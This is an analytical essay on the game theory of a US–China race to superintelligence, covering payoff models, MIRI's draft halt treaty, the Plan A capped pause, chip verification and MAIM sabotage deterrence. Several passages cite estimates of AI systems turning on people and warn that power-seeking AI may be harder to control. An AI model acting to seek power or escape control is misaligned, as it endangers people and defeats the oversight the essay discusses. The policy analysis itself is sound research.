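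The model assumes that if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, with no risk of catastrophe. This assumption favours a pause because it makes mutual restraint worth 0.5 to each state, whereas a permanent ban would leave both with nothing. If mutual restraint were worth 0, breakout would remain attractive until *C* reached 5.7, the same figure that *W*/(*W* + *D*) gives for a 15 per cent risk. A pause that both sides expect to end in safe development should therefore be easier to sustain than a permanent ban.

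The 15 per cent estimate of the chance of catastrophe is also open to dispute. It is based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecasts for human extinction are often nearer 5 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk, the first threshold for equal rivals rises to about 2.9 and the second falls to about 5.2. The second falls because the model ties speed to risk, so a state that takes fewer risks gains less by racing.

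### Why the laggard may race while the leader pauses

Suppose the capability gap is 0.2, with the other values as in the first example. If both states pause, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning and the laggard 12 per cent. Racing against a paused rival would raise the leader's chance to 97 per cent or the laggard's to 38 per cent. The leader would take on a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe to gain nine percentage points. The laggard would more than triple its chance of winning, and it has much less to lose in a catastrophe because it would probably have lost the race anyway.

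Once *C* is above about 1.4, the leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard races, even against a paused leader, until *C* reaches about 3.6. Subversion is the region between these two values, where a leader that understands the danger cannot get an agreement because the laggard has no reason to sign. Above 3.6, both pause, and trust is no longer a problem because the laggard knows the leader will pause anyway.

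An unequal race can thus be easier or harder to stop than an equal one, depending on how bad the laggard thinks a catastrophe would be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that the laggard is more likely to develop AI unsafely. For the United States and China, though, nobody has shown how many months of lead correspond to a gap of 0.2.

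### When the rivals can adjust their speed

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

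They also find three ranges for the danger from racing, which they measure as a constant rate of disaster. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own progress, *β* the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, perpetual racing is not stable, because a leader would gain by pausing for a while even if its rival never did. Between these two thresholds, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable.

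With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make the companies slow down. They give up less by slowing down when safety research is faster, because they can still advance quickly without outpacing it.

A larger *β* also lowers the first cutoff, which is surprising because intense rivalry destroyed the agreement in the model of Catalini and colleagues. The results differ because here each company sees the other's progress at once and can respond before a lead opens up. When Fudenberg and Koh let the companies hide new models until deployment, slowing down becomes harder to sustain.

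### Racing is still an equilibrium

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine companies that would stop if their rivals did, but suspect that a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Each company also learns that a rival has stopped only after a delay. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Two rational companies become unlikely to race forever only when trust is high. A government can therefore race even when it correctly believes that the danger is real and that its rival would rather stop.

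Katzke and Futerman reply that verification can supply the missing trust. In a stag hunt, neither side has a reason to cheat once inspections show that the other is holding back, even though the payoffs have not changed. Katzke and Futerman also suggest that rational states would need little enforcement, since each would know that the other had nothing to gain from breaking out. This holds only if both governments are confident that they are in a stag hunt. If one suspects that the other sees a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that its rival is rational gives it more reason to expect cheating.

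Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They consider that certainty unrealistic because a state's choices affect its rival's, and a state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary. Writing in 2025, they also doubted that a race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and many leading models were public.

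*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes a similar view of China in October 2026. It cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for reaching superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is one company's plan, and Beijing could presumably overrule it. But in the stag hunt at *C* = 2 above, an American government would race if it thought there was even a 25 per cent chance that China was racing.

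### Governments that want to win more

Both *D* in the simple formula and *C* in the Roussel model represent how harmful governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm has been rising since 2023, but convincing only one government is not enough, as in the RAND model.

Governments may also disagree about values. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, much as some Cold War hawks said "better dead than Red". This is a fear of losing, so it raises the trust needed for restraint but does not change the threshold *W*/(*W* + *D*). Such officials could still keep to an agreement if they were sure enough that the other side was doing the same.

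A leader who badly wants superintelligence is harder to persuade to hold back. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people already alive, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. If a leader thought a safe win was nine times as good as doom is bad, the probability of doom would have to exceed 90 per cent before restraint became the better choice.

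A superintelligence that the rival built safely might also give this leader much of what they want, such as a longer life. The leader therefore objects to the delay itself, so inspections would not help much, and a long pause would fail the participation condition. Bostrom told a critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this was only one part of a more complicated moral view, not the view he would endorse all things considered.

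Katzke and Futerman rule out such leaders by assuming that states put survival first. That assumption may be fair for a state, but the people who run it can have other priorities. Roussel and colleagues admit that they treat each country as a single rational actor, whereas an American president's party faces an election every four years and may put its short-term interests ahead of the country's.

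## The case for a verified halt or cap on frontier AI

If each government would hold back once it knew the other was doing so, an agreement has to let each confirm that the other is holding back. In July 2026, AI company employees called for an international effort to pace AI development but did not specify its terms.

One detailed proposal would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI until superintelligence can be made safe, which could take decades. Another would let development continue under a shared cap, pause it before it reaches superintelligence, and restart it later.

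### MIRI's draft treaty

The proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains their full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the agreement and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Any new decision would need both countries' consent, so a deadlock would leave the restrictions in place. Other states could join without a seat on the council. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

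The main limit is on the computation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

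The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the top limit would have ruled it out.

Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so the clusters left unmonitored would be of little use for a banned training run.

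Better algorithms could defeat these limits. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. After four years at that rate, a training run of just over 10^22 FLOP could match one that once took 10^24. The draft therefore bans research into more powerful or more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Countries could still run existing models and develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

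A government that suspected a breach would first ask for an explanation, which the other side would have to give within five days. It could then ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If the council found a breach, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

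A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would still have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers. The other side could also attack without the council's permission, since the council reviews protective actions only afterwards. Enforcement against a great power depends mostly on these clauses.

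Under the draft, the country under attack should neither treat a measured strike as a provocation nor retaliate. That is a lot to expect of a nuclear power caught cheating. The draft's examples of past strikes and sabotage are the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and neither country had nuclear weapons. The withdrawal clause has a similar weakness. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, which a state leaving in order to race would be unlikely to do. MIRI's researchers mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

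### Who would sign MIRI's draft

| | Gives up | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Its lead in AI, new frontier models, research on better algorithms and chips | A monitored halt in China, a veto, continued use of existing models |
| **China** | The chance to overtake, progress on its own AI chips | A halt to the American lead, a veto, easier purchases of foreign AI chips |
| **Third country** | Frontier ambitions, control over its larger clusters | Access to chips and supervised computing, help with costs, less danger from others' AI |

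Access to chips could give China a real incentive to join. The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, which would probably loosen American export controls. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need Washington's consent.

The United States has more to lose. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their treaty gives up the American lead, but argue that no government should accept even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. By the formula *W*/(*W* + *D*), however, a 10 per cent risk is enough only for a government that thinks catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A government might also doubt that the halt would ever end, since lifting it could require years of proven success in alignment and a consensus that the methods work. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that doubt would make the halt harder to sustain.

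If both did sign, large breaches would be hard to hide. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100s, but they concede that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary hardware might escape notice. They also wrote in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of greatly advancing AI research, and that inspectors could therefore concentrate on training. Once models can do much of that research, inspectors would have to monitor what the permitted models are working on, which is harder.

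### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a story. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the 2029 agreement.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, describes the terms. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, mainly through sales records and the high power use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Those chips go into data centres that each side can audit.

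Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training and selling models under a capability cap that both countries raise by the same amount at the same time. During the pause from 2035 to 2040, the expert-level systems stay in heavily guarded data centres and work on alignment. Development towards superintelligence resumes once the researchers trust the results.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, adds two terms in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). AI companies would have to publish how they train their models, so that other countries could catch up and outsiders could spot unsafe practices. If the deal collapsed, the data centres built under it would be destroyed, because otherwise the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before.

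The pause could continue past 2040 if alignment remained unsolved, but it is meant to end within a decade or two, because arms control agreements tend to break down eventually and better chips and algorithms would in time let almost anyone train dangerous AI. Another reason is that a country might have hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips. It would have about 66 times as much computing power in the open as in secret, and the AI Futures Project calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan models how long such a pause can last.

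| | Gives up | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Its lead, secrecy in AI research, sole control over its chip supply | Slower and safer development without China overtaking, most of AI's economic benefits |
| **China** | Secrecy in AI research, sole control over its chip supply | An enforced tie in a race it is losing, the same economic benefits |
| **Third country** | Independent AI development, with little or no vote on the rules | Data centres on its territory, access to the models, a share of the wealth |

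Plan A offers governments more than MIRI's halt does. In its scenario, AI keeps improving until 2035 and the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033. Countries eventually agree to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. A government that believed even part of this would expect to lose much less by signing Plan A than by signing MIRI's halt.

China has a clear reason to sign if it expects to lose the race. America's reason is weaker, and here the scenario relies on goodwill. Astral Codex Ten explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. The scenario therefore assumes that the participation condition holds for the country most likely to fail it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly objected that politicians do not connect AI with China in the way the scenario needs them to by 2028. The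 AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent.

### How big a lead a cheater could get

Either agreement could survive some cheating if the cheater gained too little to win the race that followed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* puts this argument into a simple model. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Winning safely is worth *W*, a race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and the state that breaks out first wins any race that does not end in catastrophe with probability *q*. Compliance pays if

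(1 − *p*)*qW* < 1

Suppose that winning is worth 1.5, complying is worth 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If the other side notices the breakout immediately and responds, the cheater's chance of winning, *q*, stays near 50 per cent and breaking out is worth 0.68. If *q* is 90 per cent, breaking out is worth 1.22, so the state cheats. The break-even point is 74 per cent. Verification can therefore deter cheating without making it impossible, as long as it keeps *q* below that level.

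If the chance of catastrophe, *p*, is above 1 − 1/*W*, or one third in this example, no lead is large enough to make cheating worthwhile. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/*W*, which does not follow from its inequality.) Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A. A government that shared those beliefs, and valued winning at 1.5, would comply however large a lead it could get. Plan A is thus most secure between governments that already hold such beliefs.

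Other assumptions make cheating more attractive. If winning is worth 2, the break-even point falls to 56 per cent. According to the paper, a state would also probably prefer defeat by a human rival to extinction. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the break-even point falls from 74 to 68 per cent.

The same inequality tests whether a state would join, with *q* now standing for its chance of winning if there is no agreement. With the paper's example numbers, staying out is worth 1.08 to a leader with an 80 per cent chance, slightly more than the agreement, although the paper suggests that such a leader might still sign. It would sign only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the laggard offered it something extra. The laggard could do so and still benefit from the agreement, because staying out is worth only 0.27 to it.

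### Sudden defection

An agreement that only monitors chips leaves each side with all its computing power, so a government could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run the same day. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this stock of chips a "compute overhang" and warns that it could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race if an agreement ended.

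The alternative is to build chips that block forbidden computations themselves. No country could then leave the agreement overnight. But if one government found a flaw that freed its own chips, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheater might build a large lead before the rival could unlock them. The paper therefore concludes that monitoring alone is probably more stable, since both sides can respond immediately.

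That conclusion fails if a short burst of forbidden activity could be decisive. In 2025 the paper considered this implausible because a breakout might have to succeed within hours. By the later years of Plan A, each side would have vast numbers of expert-level AI systems and far more chips than when it signed, so a breakout could be much faster than in 2025. The threat to destroy the new data centres has to compensate for that speed, and it works only if the other side can carry it out in time.

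MIRI's draft deals with the problem mainly by keeping AI weaker. A defector would have to start from models that inspectors had kept from improving, and the Executive Council could limit chip production to prevent either side from stockpiling. MIRI acknowledges that destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, since a defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild. It keeps the chips because existing AI is useful, and trusts that governments will be willing to act on what inspectors find.

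The overhang may also discourage a breakout by making the race that follows more dangerous. If the first mover has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and winning is still worth 1.5, a breakout is no longer worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 26 per cent. But this deters only a government that believes the risk is that high.

### Objections to Plan A

The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives governments a way to see and destroy each other's computing power, but no procedure for deciding what to allow. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that a country would put much of its economy at a rival's mercy on such terms.

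One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better system, but still considered transparency with improvised bargaining an improvement on the current situation. That may be true, but a government still would not know what it was agreeing to. Under MIRI's draft, the ban at least stays in force by default if the parties disagree, while Plan A needs a new agreement each time the cap is raised.

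The critic also worries that China might use the power to destroy data centres if its economy depended less on AI than America's, or that a rash president might use it in an unrelated quarrel. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments might have to rely on a divided panel of experts to tell whether a dangerous AI project was under way. A threat meant to satisfy the compliance condition could therefore make states less willing to join.

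A further objection is that China may not think it needs a deal. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The hardware model supports this reply in part. With its example numbers, two rivals with even chances of winning would both sign, because staying out is worth only 0.68 to each. But their decisions depend on what they believe their chances are, and if each thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, both would refuse.

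The critic's third complaint is about privacy. Governments would have physical access to the computers that run almost all AI, and Plan A allows only a small part of that computing to run with a guarantee that nobody stores users' data. The author replied that the plan would still work if much more of the computing had that guarantee. Another commenter asked why the two governments would choose the version with privacy. Neither would have much reason to punish the other for spying on its own citizens, so the privacy guarantee could fail while the rest of the agreement held.

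A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that controls on data centres would not help if someone published an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict the circulation of AI research and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo's team answered that Plan A does slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if both governments knew the algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. Each would then have to be frightened enough of its own system to hold back whatever the other did, which is a much harder condition to meet than a stag hunt's.

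Some readers would rather stop AI development, which the Plan A scenario calls Plan S. An outside *Executive summary* of Plan A gives two reasons against this: the pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed. The scenario's authors nevertheless told one reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than their own.

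### Countries outside the deal

Even if the United States and China both complied, another country could build superintelligence. MIRI's researchers estimate that a US pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. Astral Codex Ten rates this risk lower and calls the inclusion of other countries in Plan A "a nice gesture", because none of them can do much with AI on its own.

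The two views are closer than they look, because both depend on controlling chips. In a separate post, MIRI notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for etching the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors. A coalition that included these suppliers could refuse to sell to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. But the Netherlands and Taiwan would have considerable bargaining power, so the agreement could not treat them as minor members.

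Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would give countries that joined access to its computing. It would restrict trade with those that stayed out and, if they tried to build superintelligence, use sabotage or force against them. For many third countries, the participation condition would hold mainly because the coalition had made staying out worse. These threats may work on a small state that depends on trade with the great powers, but they are less certain to work on a determined one. MIRI notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

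Outsiders can also undermine compliance by the United States and China. MIRI warns that members who doubted they could stop an outside project might leave the agreement and race. Suppose both countries see a 10 per cent chance that an outsider will reach superintelligence while they wait, and think that racing would prevent it. If that outcome is worth 0 to each of them, mutual restraint is worth 0.9 instead of 1. In the hardware model's example, the break-even point for cheating then falls from 74 to 67 per cent, so inspectors would have to catch a breakout sooner even if the two countries trusted each other as much as before.

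## The case for deterrence by threatened retaliation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base deterrence on the threat of sabotage and military strikes, which MIRI's draft treaty keeps as a last resort. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so each would threaten to disable the other's most dangerous projects. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction. If the threat works, a state can no longer expect to gain from a breakout, and the compliance condition can hold even between governments that have signed no agreement.

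### How the threat is meant to work

A state alarmed by a rival's AI project would escalate in steps, starting with covert sabotage, moving to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatening targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that these steps give the rival a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat should be triggered by an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no people involved. They consider this the most plausible path to dominance and also a plausible way to lose control, so even the leader's allies would have reason to object.

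Neither government has to believe the other's promises. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. Frontier training also needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The simplest form of MAIM therefore needs no treaty. More stable forms would add agreed red lines and inspections, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept more readily under this threat.

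The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly helpful. A state deters a nuclear attack by keeping enough weapons safe to strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the prize, *V*, that would make a first strike worthwhile. If the strike costs *I* to launch, destroys the enemy's arsenal with probability *π* and otherwise brings retaliation costing *D*, it pays only when

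*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, an attacker needs a prize of about 12 if it has a 90 per cent chance of disarming its enemy, and 910 if the chance is 10 per cent. The paper argues that nothing comparable protects the loser of an AGI race, because the winner either controls its AGI and dominates the loser completely, or loses control of it and ruins both.

MAIM therefore has to stop the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that MAIM lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence reliable, including certainty about who attacked and confidence that a retaliatory strike would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because it relies on the sabotage itself to stop the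 project, whether or not the victim can tell who did it.

Some scholars doubt that winning the race would end nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that a nuclear state could use decoys and disconnect its weapons from outside networks, and that no attacker could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state could tolerate losing the race, so its threat to risk war over data centres would be less credible.

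### Seeing the rival's project

A government can respond to a breakout only if it notices one, and an AI project can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, adds that the easiest things to count, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, partly because its developers had improved their algorithms. A government could mistake a national cloud-computing project for an attempt to build superintelligence and attack it, or miss a new design and lose the race. Its rival would also have reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it. Even honest monitoring could be risky, because a spy who can tell how close a project is to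 superintelligence may also be able to steal the means of building it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government that needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line cannot credibly threaten to respond when it does. It would have to threaten other targets, such as unrelated AI projects. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but some of AI's benefits would arrive later.

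Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive the attack would have to be.

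A state that attacks a power grid knows what it is doing, but a company that hands slightly more of its research to AI each month may not know when it has gone too far, and its government may not know either. Uncertainty about the punishment can make a state cautious, but it may have no clear way to comply if it doesn't know what counts as an offence.

### Whether sabotage would stop it

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but did not stop it. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*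 that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects some arguments for deterrence. AI computing is still concentrated in relatively few places, and protecting it would take time and money, which might let the laggard catch up. An attacker could also tamper with a model, or merely claim to have done so, and the leader might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes.

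Even reliable sabotage may not deter a state from breaking out. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it may as well try to break out. The running example lends this objection some support. Suppose sabotage works 80 per cent of the time and puts the state back where it would have been under mutual restraint. Breaking out is then worth 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 2.64, more than the 2.5 from complying.

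However, a failed project also wastes money and may provoke further attacks. A loss of 0.175 on top of the failure would be enough to make this breakout unprofitable, or 0.7 if sabotage worked only half the time. Unreliable sabotage therefore needs to be combined with punishment. MIRI warns that this would push governments towards broader attacks, which are more likely to escalate than an attempt to block one project.

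Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence. The rival would have to divert resources from research to protection, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. If it refused to negotiate and instead fortified its data centres, other states would learn something about its intentions.

Any such protection may be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers pass today's frontier without a big data centre that rivals could attack. AI could also help developers find and fix the weaknesses that covert sabotage relies on, leaving missiles as the main threat. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

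Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still consider deterrence worth studying because researchers could use the years of delay to work on alignment. They also warn that during the delay, governments that rely on AI to hold off an adversary may want systems that are good at seeking power, which could be harder to control. But governments would train AI to favour their own side anyway, so it is unclear how much MAIM would add to this danger.

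### Whether a state would carry out the threat

Sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In that case, the threat of nuclear retaliation could deter China from carrying out the sabotage that was meant to deter the United States.

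The decision depends heavily on what the attacker thinks it will lose by waiting. Suppose a successful attack restores mutual restraint, worth 2.5 to the attacker, while a failed one leaves both sides racing, worth 1.0. If the attack has an even chance of working, it improves the attacker's payoff by 0.75 on average. If war would reduce that payoff by 100, attacking is worthwhile only when the risk of war is below 0.75 per cent. Now suppose the attacker expects total defeat, valued at −50, unless the attack works. It should then accept a risk of war of up to about 26 per cent. The threat is therefore most credible when a government is desperate, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

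The target could threaten to damage the attacker's AI projects in return. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that this would deter a state that was losing the race. That state might welcome the exchange because its rival would lose more. The target would have to threaten something worse, which may be harder to believe. The target may also be unable to prove who carried out a small, covert attack. These difficulties make the lower steps of MAIM more credible, but attacks small enough to deny may not do much damage.

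Governments now treat AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change once officials understand the stakes. They argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war and that sabotage would be self-defence. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Mazarr expects AI to advance unevenly through many small steps, so governments would not face a single moment when they had to choose between war and subjugation. He writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts seem to see the competition as gradual too.

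Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plausible story can become unlikely when each step depends on the one before. They also don't cover whether the resulting standoff would last long enough to make superintelligence safe.

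### Sparing a state that holds back

A state has little reason to comply if it expects an attack anyway. Arnold describes how fear could give each government a reason to strike first, because each thinks its rival will strike if the rival believes superintelligence is close. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an essay that Mazarr quotes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine one side firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes that the most advanced system yet is being trained there. They also observe that deterrence works only if the main decision-makers already understand it, and some may not.

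Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that without MAIM's red lines and gradual steps, states would attack with less warning. That may be true of two states that are racing. But for a state that has stopped racing, the chance of a mistaken attack is a drawback of this kind of enforcement.

The state making the threat must also restrain its own AI development. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own. A Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own development, which would make it easier for Washington to agree to a slowdown.

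Supporters of MAIM would put data centres in remote areas, so that an attack would kill fewer people if deterrence failed, and avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival might take as preparation for a breakout. Mueller considers this difficult because private companies own most American AI infrastructure and much of it has backups elsewhere.

Other analysts recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they also disperse and harden their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and do not try to restrict the pace of AI development. These measures would protect a state from a mistaken attack, but would also protect a state that is cheating. If both countries adopted them, neither could easily use sabotage to enforce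 a pause, and the agreement would need another penalty for cheating.

### Penalties inside a treaty

Members of a treaty could punish a cheater without violence by imposing economic sanctions, stopping its chip supply, withdrawing its access to shared computing or resuming development themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but say that few people have proposed anything more specific. They add that if cheating could bring global dominance, the penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small breaches.

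Mueller argues that rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. Chip deliveries meet both conditions, because a supplier can stop the next shipment without a vote in the UN Security Council. But a country that already has a large stockpile of chips has less to lose. The United States could also withhold chips from China more easily than China could withhold them from the United States, so the two countries would probably need different penalties.

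These penalties have to take effect before a breakout succeeds, because a state with a decisive advantage could force the others to lift them.

### Why harsher penalties can fail

It may seem that a treaty should simply threaten the harshest penalty available. The trouble is that inspectors can accuse the innocent. Let *F* be the cost of the penalty to the state that suffers it, *d* the chance that a cheat suffers it in time, and *f* the chance that an honest state suffers it by mistake. In the running example, cheating is worth 3.2 − *dF* and complying is worth 2.5 − *fF*. Compliance pays if

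*F* ≥ (breakout − mutual restraint)/(*d* − *f*) = 0.7/(*d* − *f*)

A state that expects a mutual race without the treaty will join only if 2.5 − *fF* is at least 1.0, which means that

*F* ≤ (mutual restraint − mutual race)/*f* = 1.5/*f*

| Chance of penalising a cheat | Chance of penalising an honest state | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty a state would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 5 per cent | 2 | 30 |
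| 40 per cent | 20 per cent | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 40 per cent | 30 per cent | 7 | 5 |
| 80 per cent | 30 per cent | 1.4 | 5 |

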